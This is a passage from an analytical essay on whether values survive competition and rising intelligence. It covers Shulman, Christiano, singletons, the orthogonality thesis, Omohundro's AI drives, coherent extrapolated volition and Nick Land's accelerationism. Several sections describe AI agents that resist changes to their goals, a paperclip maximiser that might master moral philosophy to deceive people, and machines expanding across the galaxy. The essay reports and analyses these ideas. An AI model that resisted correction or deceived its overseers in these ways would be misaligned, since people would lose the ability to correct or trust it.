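Carl Shulman, who studies the far future, answered Hanson in 2012 with a story about two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts and create the happy people afterwards.

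Any self-copying probe would need to carry a huge amount of data to navigate and build things. An extra instruction to create good lives later would add very little, and Shulman suggests it might slow the Eudaimonians' probes by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. The expansion of our universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race would end long before this gap mattered, as it eventually would in an infinite universe. Probes could also compare spare copies of their instructions and correct any errors, so their goals would hardly mutate.

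Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a more general argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). An agent with any goal for the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now. So among agents that plan ahead, selection should favour those that care most about the long run, whatever their goals, just as patient investors end up richer than impatient ones. Christiano thinks selection mainly favours patience, while others have since argued that it favours wanting intelligence for its own sake.

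He argues that history doesn't look like this because animals and people rarely plan far ahead and can't pass on their values accurately. A charitable foundation also struggles to preserve its values, because it must hire staff from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's. Machines that planned for the long term and copied themselves exactly would have neither problem.

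In the Sabbath example, patience would mean working every day until the competition is over and then resting. This would remove the gap in growth, so the Sabbath-keepers would retain their 99%. But they would go centuries without keeping the Sabbath, and people who value it as a weekly duty would think they had already given it up.

Some values can be postponed with little loss. Shulman's Eudaimonians lose little by waiting, because they mainly want there to be many happy people eventually. But a person who believes in equal liberty can't keep slaves for a thousand years to make a free society possible afterwards. Carlsmith mentions several similar cases. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may want to prevent suffering that the most competitive methods would cause, and may have to protect fragile biological humans whom their rivals could abandon. These are all exceptions to what he calls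 the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for others.

Waiting also requires a group to keep its goal for a very long time. A commenter on Christiano's post asked why we should expect agents with stable, long-term goals to survive against rivals without them. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. The commenter answered that the value-stable agents humans could build in time might still be too inefficient to survive the competition. Christiano's reply is reasonable for a competitor that can't plan at all, but less convincing for one that plans well and doesn't check whether its values are changing, because it would save the resources that checking takes. Christiano also admitted that his argument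 didn't cover the short term, and that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence.

Some resources must also be left after the race to settle space. Carlsmith's version of the Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would also have to burn resources in the early stages, but he expects them to stop as the reachable universe fills up, because there would be little left to race for. How much would survive depends on how much speed the burning adds and on whether settlers could defend what they had saved. Many people Carlsmith has met are confident that defence would be easier than attack in space, and their level of confidence surprises him.

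Even if the reply works, it works for any patient group. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, shows why this matters with the *replicator equation*, a standard tool in evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share grows when its values spread faster than average. The Sabbath example uses this equation with two groups, and Neil Crawford uses it with three. In his example, people who care about the far future and share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The first group peaks at just over 20% of the population, when fanatics already make up about half, and then declines.

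Crawford chose these numbers as an illustration, and he thinks it implausible that any one group would stay ahead for good. But the numbers are enough to show that selection for patience need not produce a future that Christiano would like. Christiano's optimism rests on a separate judgment about what people want in the long term. He expects that a world shaped by humanity's combined long-term values would be perhaps 10 times worse, by his standards, than one shaped by his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He says his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

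### Ending the competition

Bostrom's solution in 2004 was a *singleton*, a single decision-making power with no serious rival, such as a world government. Alexander wants something similar, which he calls a Gardener. A singleton could tax the faster group instead of banning it. In the Sabbath example, cutting the seven-day workers' growth from 7% to 6% would keep the shares at 99% and 1% for as long as the tax lasted.

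The singleton would have to enforce its rules on everyone, which would be very hard once people had left for the stars. On a mailing list in March 1998, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that nearby colonists could enforce the rules. Hanson answered that property rights would slow the frontier down if they had any effect at all, and that the resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. So the rules would probably have to be built into the ships before anybody left.

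Several large powers might limit competition to some extent, as a singleton could. Dai suggested that each could concentrate its resources on its borders and leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, though he said someone would have to build a model to find out. An alien civilisation that had never limited its own competition could also defeat one that had.

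A singleton may have competition inside it. A king with no foreign enemies still depends on generals and officials, who compete with each other and may replace him. Christiano's foundation could lose its founder's values even if it had no rivals. A singleton would therefore need a way to keep its own values as well as the power to control everyone else.

A singleton might also have the wrong values from the start, with nobody left to correct them. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require considerable control over competition, at least from agents that want only to grow. But he warns that attempting this could lead to totalitarian rule or an end to learning and experiment. He also thinks unlimited competition might be better than people expect, perhaps with the mixture of good and bad we see in nature today. So the case for a singleton depends on how likely it is to go wrong and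 how bad competition would be without it.

Timing also matters. After a century, the Sabbath-keepers would still own 97% of the wealth and could easily pass a law to protect their day of rest, but they might not see the need. After seven centuries, they would own only 8% and would have to persuade the seven-day workers to accept such a law.

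## The case that goals are independent of intelligence, 2003–2014

The Sabbath-keepers could lose their society to the seven-day workers even if they all still wanted a day of rest. They might also stop wanting one just because they became much more intelligent. The example of an AI that wants only paperclips dates from about 2003. Over the following decade, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others used it and similar cases to argue that intelligence need not change what a mind wants.

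### One search, any goal

Bostrom's basic argument is that planning works the same way whatever the goal. A planner predicts the results of each action and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Greater intelligence improves the predictions and the search through possible actions. The goal appears only in the utilities, so someone could replace "number of free people" with "number of paperclips" there without changing anything else.

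Researchers have written exact formulas for agents like this with unlimited computing power, and Yudkowsky points out that the formulas work with any utilities, so orthogonality is plainly true for those imaginary agents. But real machines have limited computing power, and the simplest formulas don't show what self-reflection would do, because they describe agents that can't modify themselves. By early 2017 researchers had designs for agents that reason about themselves and keep their goals, but these agents' computing time grew roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the statements they consider. At n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. Yudkowsky sees no sign that efficient versions will exist only for agents with kind goals, and thinks anyone who expects this should explain why.

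Human minds are a poor guide to what is possible, because they are so alike. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem far apart, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and an AI could differ from both of them far more than they differed from each other. Yudkowsky adds that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and so that many chances for one of them to have any given goal. He admits that this argument would work equally well for any other property. A large number of designs also can't make a contradictory mind possible.

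A philosopher might defend orthogonality by appealing to David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. On this view, a mind could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and still want only paperclips. But Hume's theory is controversial, so Bostrom describes three ways orthogonality could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. A mind might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, although it still steers the world towards a goal.

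The weak thesis holds if even one of these is possible. Bostrom doesn't show that any of them describes the machines people will build.

### Paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky also uses the aliens who offer a million dollars for each paperclip to support the strong thesis. A person who accepts their offer has to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and which plan would produce a great many. These are questions of fact, and their answers are the same whether the person wants paperclips or money. So a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could run the same search and find the same plans. Yudkowsky concludes that it could be at least as good at making paperclips as an equally intelligent agent working for pay.

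Yudkowsky argues that such a machine could succeed despite its narrow goal and lack of curiosity. If you can see how studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, an equally intelligent machine can see it too. It would do the research for the sake of the paperclips, just as people working for the aliens would remember to stop and eat.

This is a good reply about finding plans, but the machine must also keep its goal. It has to make sure that it still wants paperclips after it improves itself, and that any machines it builds want them too. The person working for pay doesn't have this problem in the same form, because their reasons for wanting money are ordinary human ones. Yudkowsky accepts that strong orthogonality would be false if some goals were especially hard to keep. (Jessica Taylor's later answer is that beliefs and values may not separate as cleanly as the argument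 assumes.)

According to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals can be stable in a powerful machine that reflects on itself. Perhaps only goals about the machine's own sense data would last, because it could check those directly while retraining itself. It couldn't check a value like equal liberty this way, because no sensor measures it. If that possibility is true, orthogonality would fail in a way that makes human values harder to preserve.

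### Why an agent would protect its goals

The main reason to expect goals to be stable comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argues that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, he imagines an arsonist trying to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books.

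Suppose the agent expects to save 1,000 books if it keeps its goal. If it accepts the arsonist's goal, it expects to become just as good at destroying books and to burn 1,000. It decides now, so it judges both futures by its current goal. Keeping that goal scores +1,000 and accepting the arsonist's scores −1,000, so the agent refuses the change. Its future self might enjoy the fires, but that enjoyment has no value under the current goal.

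Yudkowsky makes the same argument using Gandhi as an example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would expect it to lead to more murders, which he doesn't want. Greater intelligence would help him work out what the pill did, but it would give him no more reason to take it.

The argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its current goal. A different agent might judge each future by the goal it would have at that time. It would give 1,000 points to saving the books and 1,000 points to burning them, so it would have no preference between them. If burning was easier and it expected to destroy 5,000 books, it would accept the arsonist's goal. It would change its goals whenever it found a goal that was easier to achieve.

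Omohundro discusses a related failure in a chess-playing robot that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can stop playing chess and just increase the number. He thinks designers can avoid this by giving the robot a goal about what happens in the world instead. The goal-protection argument therefore applies to agents that have goals about the world and use their present goals to judge changes to themselves. Whether a machine is like that depends on how people build it.

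Omohundro expects machines to become more like this as they improve. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore keep spending money to travel in circles forever. A machine that found such an inconsistency in itself would have a reason to remove it, and to write its goals down clearly so that later versions could follow them.

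Humans don't seem to behave like this. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that people are not expected utility maximisers and don't often try to become more rational. If intelligent humans lack these drives, then intelligence alone doesn't guarantee them, and the argument needs more assumptions about how machines will differ from us. Omohundro could reply that machines, unlike humans, will be able to inspect and rewrite their own minds, which is one such assumption.

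An agent would protect bad goals as carefully as good ones. Armstrong (2015) notes that most values would lead an agent to resist later attempts to update them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to give a machine rough values and correct them as it learns. A machine with Saffin's values would have the same reason to protect its belief in natural slavery as a machine with Sewall's values would have to protect its belief in equal liberty.

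### When it would change them

Bostrom thinks that keeping the same goals could matter even more to software than survival. A program that can copy itself does not need any particular copy to survive, as long as one of them continues to pursue its goal. But he also describes several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals.

One reason for an agent to change its own goals is to win trust. Suppose an agent could make a deal worth 20 to it, but its partner will agree only after checking that the agent values keeping promises for its own sake. If keeping the promise means losing 5, the agent gains 15 by adopting the new value. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, extend this argument to threats and resistance to blackmail. Changing goals for this reason works only if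 others can at least partly observe them.

An agent might also change its goals to please or frustrate others who want it to have different ones. It may even have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming a more compassionate person, in which case it would want to change.

Goals can also take too many resources to store. Suppose keeping part of a goal uses resources worth 1 unit, and that part has a one in 10,000 chance of ever affecting a decision, in which case it would be worth 500 units. Its expected benefit is only 0.05 units, so the agent does better to delete it. Human values that matter only in rare emergencies might be lost this way.

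Bostrom mentions two further cases in footnotes. An agent whose ontology changes may have to restate its goals in new terms, which can lead to an ontological crisis. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence about similar agents elsewhere might become altruistic towards them, because its doing so would be evidence that they had become altruistic too. He adds that the agent could get the same result by acting altruistically without changing its goals.

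In most of these cases, the agent's old goals give it a reason to make the change, so it isn't value drift. But the new goal can outlast that reason. The agent that came to value promises must go on keeping them even when doing so no longer benefits it, or its partner would have been foolish to trust it. After many such changes, an agent could end up with goals it would have hated at the start, unless it looked several steps ahead each time.

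People often accept changes to their own values. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. The argument that goals stay stable is therefore much stronger for a machine with a precisely stated goal than for the humans whose values the machine is supposed to preserve.

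### How much of human value must be passed on

If a machine will protect whatever goal it has, getting the goal right matters a great deal. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human "morals and metamorals" in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

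He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't mind repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had really done either. In a third case, a machine makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

Leaving a value out of a machine's goal can be very damaging because the machine then has no reason to use any resources on it. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources and its only goal is to make people comfortable. If protecting their liberty would take one unit, the machine will use that unit for comfort instead, even when the extra comfort is tiny.

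How bad this is depends on how values combine. Suppose we score comfort and liberty from 0 to 1. A future with perfect comfort and no liberty is worth 1 out of a possible 2 if we add the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. Yudkowsky's claim requires at least some human values to combine more like a product. He supports this mainly with examples, and people may disagree about those. Someone who thinks only happiness matters could welcome a future of one perfect experience repeated forever.

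Another possible objection is that evolution would give any successful mind a sense of boredom, since exploring is useful. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient planner would explore only while doing so was useful, then repeat the best option it had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful means into a final value, which need not happen in other minds.

His examples involve a single mind that controls everything. If many agents with different goals shared the future, one agent's omission would matter less. But those agents might then have to compete like Hanson's colonists, who could spare no resources for music.

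Yudkowsky would be happy for the future to contain strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. He wants to preserve values fairly high on Hanson's ladder of abstraction, such as consciousness, variety, real discovery and free choice, rather than every detail of the present.

### What people would want if they knew more

It would be very hard to write down everything that needs to be passed on. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already argued against trying. In his example, an AI given ten moral principles by its programmers would ignore everything missing from the list, even if it followed the principles as intended, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. He proposed that the AI should instead work out what people would want under better conditions.

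Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is inside. You know that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't help him. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this informed wish Fred's *volition*.

The AI would do something similar for all of humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. This can override a strong present desire. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

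Some of these predictions would be unreliable. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, *muddle* for how much they contradict each other, and *distance* for how hard they would be to explain to the person today. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should ask its programmers or shut down safely rather than guess.

He also suggested that distant wishes should count more as warnings than as orders. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a good reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. Later in the essay, he was less sure that programmers should build this rule into the first version.

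Coherent extrapolated volition allows values to change a great deal, as Yudkowsky intended. He notes that slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and wonders which of our own practices will come to seem as bad as slavery does now. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school among the possibilities.

The people whose wishes the AI examines and the method it uses to extend them are supposed to be fixed at the start. The method could change later, however. In a mailing-list post from June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolated humanity might alter the process or choose to run something other than a friendly AI. The connection to human wishes must last, so that better-informed people would approve of each change. The AI's intelligence should help it find out what they would approve of without adding any goals. The proposal therefore works only if something like orthogonality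 is true in practice.

If someone had run this process in Massachusetts in 1701, it would have included Adam as well as Saffin. If Mowshowitz is right about how people from the past would change on reflection, the colonists would probably have come to reject slavery. If Hanson is right, they would also have kept much of their religion and their respect for elders, and we might not like the result. Saffin might not have liked it either, because the process could have discarded his belief in natural ranks and still counted as faithful to his volition.

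Yudkowsky allows that people's wishes may not converge. Where they don't, he wants the AI to leave options open for people to decide later. This protects people's ability to keep developing their values, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular value they hold today will survive.

### Would a wiser mind see the truth?

Many people think that a sufficiently rational mind would discover what is right and want to do it. If some things are objectively worth pursuing, a mind brilliant at mathematics and physics should be able to discover what they are. A machine built to make paperclips would realise that they aren't worth a galaxy. A moral realist can add that such a machine might need to master human moral philosophy to deceive us, and that it would be strange if it never used that knowledge to question its own goal.

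Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

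He makes the same reply about morality. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might lack whatever ability that understanding requires and still be better than any human at achieving its goals.

Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be making a moral mistake, because it wouldn't be thinking about morality. When it rewrites its code, it considers which version would lead to the most paperclips, not which goal is justified. If it can surround a star with solar collectors, it is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent or say that it truly understands right and wrong.

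These are good replies to someone who thinks that intelligence includes goodness by definition. A realist can instead claim that the ability to recognise moral reasons is part of general reasoning, so a mind without it would be worse at other things too. Bostrom's reply assumes that a mind can reason well in general without recognising moral reasons, which this realist denies. But the realist then has to explain what the paperclip maximiser would be bad at. If it can do physics, run companies and predict what philosophers will say, it is hard to see which practical ability it would lack.

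Moral realism doesn't imply that reasoning will lead every mind to the truth, either. Reasoning can make a person's views more consistent without making them correct. Saffin's defence of slavery, for example, was fairly consistent with his acceptance of servitude. If someone starts from bad enough premises, becoming more consistent might not make them any better.

Even if the realist is right, present human values might not survive. A mind that discovered the moral truth would keep equal liberty only if equal liberty was part of that truth. A realist should be happy with that outcome, but someone who wants to preserve human values even if they are false may not be.

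### From what is possible to what will happen

Defenders of orthogonality sometimes treat a possible outcome as a likely one. Suppose there are a million possible designs for a superintelligent machine, and only ten of them care about equal liberty. If people chose a design at random, they would have a one in 100,000 chance of getting one of the ten. If they aimed for those ten and succeeded half the time, the chance would be 50%. The same designs are possible in both cases, so knowing what is possible doesn't help us decide which chance is closer to reality.

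Bostrom says we could predict a machine's goals from what competent designers intended, or from the human brain it was copied from, so he doesn't assume they will be random. But he says it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That second claim is a forecast about engineering, so it needs evidence about how people build AI and how their methods produce goals.

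The possibility claim still matters in practice. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for discussing orthogonality: people can build a nice AI, and they can also fail, in which case the AI won't become nice by itself.

A forecast also depends on when goals become stable. Gandhi refuses the pill because he already has firm values and knows what the pill would do. An AI still in training may have neither firm values nor that kind of knowledge, so its goals could change many times before it has a goal clear enough to protect or understands enough to protect it.

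## Nick Land's case that intelligence becomes its own goal, 1992–2014

Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue that a machine with a clear goal would try to keep it, however intelligent it became. The British philosopher Nick Land, the best-known defender of diagonality, thinks that the more intelligent minds become, the more they will want intelligence for its own sake, whatever they wanted at first. He arrived at this view through French philosophy and a theory of capitalism, and argued for it most clearly on his blog in 2013 and 2014.

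### Capitalism as a machine that improves itself

Land lectured at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998 (Wikipedia, *Nick Land*). His book *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992) is about Georges Bataille, a French writer preoccupied with waste and death. In it, Land treats the human self as something to dissolve, and he objects even to the skeleton as an image of death because it still looks human (Triple Ampersand, *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot*, 2020).

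By 1994 he thought capitalism would do the dissolving. Two other French writers, Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, had suggested in 1972 that revolutionaries might push the market further instead of withdrawing from it. Land agreed, and the *Editors' Introduction* to his collected writings describes his aim as accelerating capitalism's break-up of society rather than criticising it. The critic Benjamin Noys later coined the word *accelerationism* for such views, as an essay in e-flux explains.

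Land also borrowed from cybernetics, the study of control systems. A thermostat works by *negative feedback*. When a room gets too warm, it turns off the heating, so the temperature stays near the chosen level. In *positive feedback*, a change causes more of the same change. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound can build into a howl. *Cyberpositive* (Plant and Land, 1994) lists things that seem to be running out of control in this way, from software viruses to the breakdown of the family.

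Capitalism involves a lot of positive feedback. A firm that buys better machines makes more profit, which it can spend on even better machines. Firms that use worse methods go bankrupt, and investors move their money elsewhere. The economy therefore keeps finding more productive methods, though nobody directs the search. Land concluded that this process is a kind of intelligence, and that computers would eventually let it continue without people.

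Land presented this idea in a talk called "Meltdown" at a Warwick conference in spring 1994. The published version, *Meltdown*, describes the Earth's capture by a "technocapital singularity". In Land's account, machines replace workers because wages are a cost. Investors don't control the process either, since they benefit only as long as they maximise profit. Humans are "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome, and he writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

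"Meltdown" lists dates at which history speeds up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them halve each time, from 256 years down to one. If the pattern continued, infinitely many further steps would be over by 2012, but humans were still in control after that year. The essay is partly science fiction, so it may be unfair to treat the list as a forecast. Still, real positive feedback usually reaches a limit. Audio feedback, for example, stops getting louder when the loudspeaker reaches its maximum volume. Land himself calls his curve "logistic", and a logistic curve levels off.

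*Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* makes a related objection from within Land's own tradition. Deleuze and Guattari thought that whenever people or money escape one structure, another forms around them. Land kept their account of escape but ignored their point that new structures form.

He also describes modernity as "an invasion from the future". Carrigan (2021) quotes a plainer version, in which all of history led to a planet-wide artificial intelligence, so in hindsight we can see that intelligence as having guided history towards itself. If each stage of growth makes the next one easier, the early stages will look like preparation to anyone who knows the outcome, even if nothing travels back in time. Land may mean something stranger about time, but his later arguments about values don't depend on it.

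### When tools become ends

Suppose a farmer buys a tractor so he can spend more time with his children. His neighbours buy tractors too, and the price of grain falls. He now has to work as many hours as before to keep up the payments, and then he needs a bigger tractor. His family life has to fit around the machine.

Land thinks modern economies turn means into ends on a huge scale. In a 2014 essay he calls this process *teleoplexy*, and the philosopher Reza Negarestani describes it as self-reinforcing. Land had already applied the idea in "Monkey Business", a 2013 blog post whose title refers to ordinary human pursuits, such as sex and status. Some of his allies on the right wanted the economy to serve a higher purpose. He replied that modernity had turned tools into ends, and that people who regretted this were defending stupidity.

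Competition has changed what the farmer does, but he still wants to be with his children. Alexander describes similar traps in *Meditations on Moloch*. To show that tools have become ends, Land has to attribute goals to the economy itself. Reliably producing a result isn't enough to show that the economy has a goal, since a river reliably produces a delta without wanting one.

Land could reply that capitalism, unlike a river, corrects its mistakes. If a factory stops making money, investors close it and try something else. This makes it more reasonable to say that the economy has a goal, but the goal might be profit rather than intelligence, since firms often cancel research that doesn't make money.

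### His politics, and what depends on them

Land later became one of the main writers of *neoreaction*, also called the Dark Enlightenment, a movement that opposes democracy and equality. He thinks people should be free to leave a society they dislike, but he has little interest in giving them a say in how it is run. He takes seriously a proposal to run states like companies, each under a chief executive. He rejects white nationalism but writes favourably about "human biodiversity", a label used by people who claim that races differ in inherited abilities such as intelligence. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that both technology billionaires and far-right thinkers have taken up his ideas.

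Land also calls himself a Social Darwinist, by which he means that natural selection applies to humans without limit, that everything valuable about us came from the mass death of the less fit, and that we degenerate whenever selection eases. On this view, a welfare state or world government that protected people from competition would do harm in the long run.

Land's claims about where values come from don't depend on his politics. A socialist who believes in evolution could accept them, and so could someone who thinks racial equality is obviously right. The claim that a mind should examine its own values doesn't depend on his politics either.

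Land's prediction that intelligence will win depends on one part of Social Darwinism, the factual claim that nobody can stop the competition. His approval of that outcome also depends on the judgment that what wins is better. Without that judgment, his theory could support the opposite politics, because someone who believed that unlimited competition would destroy everything human would have a very good reason to regulate it.

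Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to keep technological acceleration without capitalism. Their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" (2013) called for an anti-capitalist left to take over technological progress and direct it towards goals that people choose together. Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, replied that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial". His claim that science exists only under capitalism is hard to believe, since the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. Technology can advance for a while under other systems, but Srnicek and Williams still have to show that a society which directs it towards chosen goals could keep up with rivals that don't.

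### The argument in four steps

Land's blog posts of 2013 and 2014 are much easier to follow than "Meltdown", though he spread the argument over several of them. It can be put like this:

1. Nature has produced final values only by enlarging instrumental ones.
2. The convergent instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, resources and better thinking, are therefore the only real purposes.
3. A mind that refuses to examine its values chooses stupidity, and will lose to one that examines them.
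4. The stable outcome is therefore an intelligence whose purpose is to improve itself.

Many people object that humanity would be doomed if Land's claim were true. Land correctly answers that this is no reason to think it false. But each step of his argument has problems.

### Where values come from

*Of Machines and Monkeys*, by the blogger Malcolm Pollack, quotes the first step of Land's argument: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, whatever natural creatures value for its own sake began as a means to something else and outgrew that role. Pollack, who defends ordinary human goals against Land, finds this plausible if nature is all there is. Love, loyalty and justice probably helped our ancestors pass on their genes. Yudkowsky's account of the human taste for novelty fits the same pattern.

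But "never" is too strong, because some traits spread only because they happen to accompany useful ones. Negarestani makes this point in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), citing the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Enjoyment of music may be an example, though researchers disagree.

"Instrumental" is also ambiguous, because it can mean useful or pursued as a means to something else. Loving their children helps parents spread their genes, but parents don't love their children for that purpose. Evolution doesn't want anything either, so parental love was useful without having been anyone's instrumental goal. A better example for Land would be a miser, who first wants money for what it can buy and ends up wanting it for its own sake. People do sometimes change in this way, but that doesn't show that every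 mind must.

The second step is that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". This doesn't follow from the first. Even if love exists only because it spread genes, people's love for an adopted child is real. If a useful origin made a value unreal, wanting intelligence for its own sake would be no more real than wanting justice, because intelligence also spread by helping our ancestors survive and reproduce.

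Some of the convergent goals also make little sense on their own, since an agent can't be efficient without something to be efficient at. A mind could want intelligence for its own sake, but that would be one possible final goal among many, which the weak orthogonality thesis already allows.

Land has another argument for this step. He calls superintelligence Pythia, after the oracle at Delphi. Whatever we want, he says, we will need Pythia to get it, so what we really want is Pythia. Negarestani answers that needing oxygen to write doesn't mean he wants oxygen rather than writing.

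Pollack argues instead that if there is a purpose beyond nature, Land is wrong to rule it out. If there isn't, he says, he is free to choose his own goals, such as loving his neighbour or making human societies healthier and happier, and Land can't tell him that these aren't real.

Even so, Land might be right about what powerful machines would do for a very long time. Jessica Taylor, who later proposed the obliqueness thesis and used to work on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes this point in her 2024 review of *Xenosystems*, a book of Land's blog posts. She imagines one machine whose goal is a good future for humans and another whose goal is to make paperclips. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, collect more of the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. Their plans might not differ in any important way for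 millions of years, and an observer who saw only those years could easily conclude that both machines' only goals were intelligence and resources. The difference would appear when they started to use what they had gathered, one to fill the galaxy with something like a human utopia and the other to fill it with paperclips.

### The will-to-think

Taylor considers the essay "Will-to-Think" Land's best argument against orthogonality. In it, Land adapts Yudkowsky's story in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it might also change his values, perhaps radically, and he can't work out how without taking it. Land asks whether we trust anything more than intelligence to guide us towards the right thing. He thinks that anyone who says yes contradicts themselves, and that people who refuse to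 think will eventually lose to people who think.

Land calls the desire to take the pill the *will-to-think*. He adds that we can't think about whether to follow it without having already started to follow it.

Taylor agrees with much of this as advice for humans, and says she would take the pill. She thinks present human values don't tell us what to do with most of the universe. In her example, a rabbit has no preference about how someone arranges the stars, because it can't think about the question. People have a less extreme version of the same problem. Someone who believes in equal liberty may have no idea what it implies if a person can be copied a million times, such as whether each copy gets a vote. They will have to think about it, which will make their value more definite and perhaps change it.

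She also thinks the will-to-think is compatible with other values. A person can want both to understand the world and to have friends, and admitting to both may make it easier to think honestly.

But Gandhi has more choices than Land gives him. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent. He could take a tenth of the pill and ask his friends whether he still seems like himself. Or he could first work out which changes to his values he would regard as improvements. Taylor answers such objections by saying that thinking about ethics will itself tend to change Gandhi's values. That may be true, but changing his values because an argument convinced him is different from having them changed by a drug's side effect. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also requires a great deal of thought about values, and it is meant to keep the results connected to what the original people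 would endorse.

It is also unclear what trusting intelligence would mean. If intelligence is the ability to model the world and achieve goals, it helps people pursue bad goals as well as good ones. A more intelligent John Saffin, for example, might have found a better way to keep Adam enslaved. Land could reply that real intelligence includes recognising what is worth doing, but that would assume the conclusion he needs to prove.

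The claim that the unreflective will lose has a similar problem, because a mind can think hard about how to achieve its goal without asking whether to change it. A paperclip machine could do more physics, economics and military planning than any human, and it isn't clear what competitive advantage it would gain by questioning its goal. Taylor accepts this limit on Land's argument. She thinks a perfected machine with a fixed goal would already have done so much thinking that a little more would hardly affect what it did.

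More reflection could even be a disadvantage in a fight. Taylor suggests that people with a strong will-to-think are slower to attack, because they want good evidence that the other side isn't thinking too. She expects that enough thought would overcome this disadvantage, but a half-reflective group might lose first.

### Would intelligence that wants itself win?

Land's last step assumes that a mind which improves itself will beat any mind that doesn't. That is probably true in most long competitions, but it doesn't favour minds that want intelligence for its own sake. As Omohundro argued, self-improvement is useful for almost any goal, so the paperclip machine would improve itself too.

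Pursuing intelligence for its own sake could be a handicap. Suppose two machines each have 100 units of resources, and each can use 10 units at a time to make itself smarter. The first upgrade brings in 15 units, the second 12 and the third 8. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and which plans ahead, will stop after two upgrades with 107 units. A machine whose goal is intelligence itself will make the third upgrade too and finish with 105. If resources decide the contest, the paperclip machine wins. Selection therefore favours more intelligence only until the next upgrade would use more resources than it brings in. Beyond that point, extra intelligence is a luxury, like the colonists' music in Hanson's model of the race to the stars.

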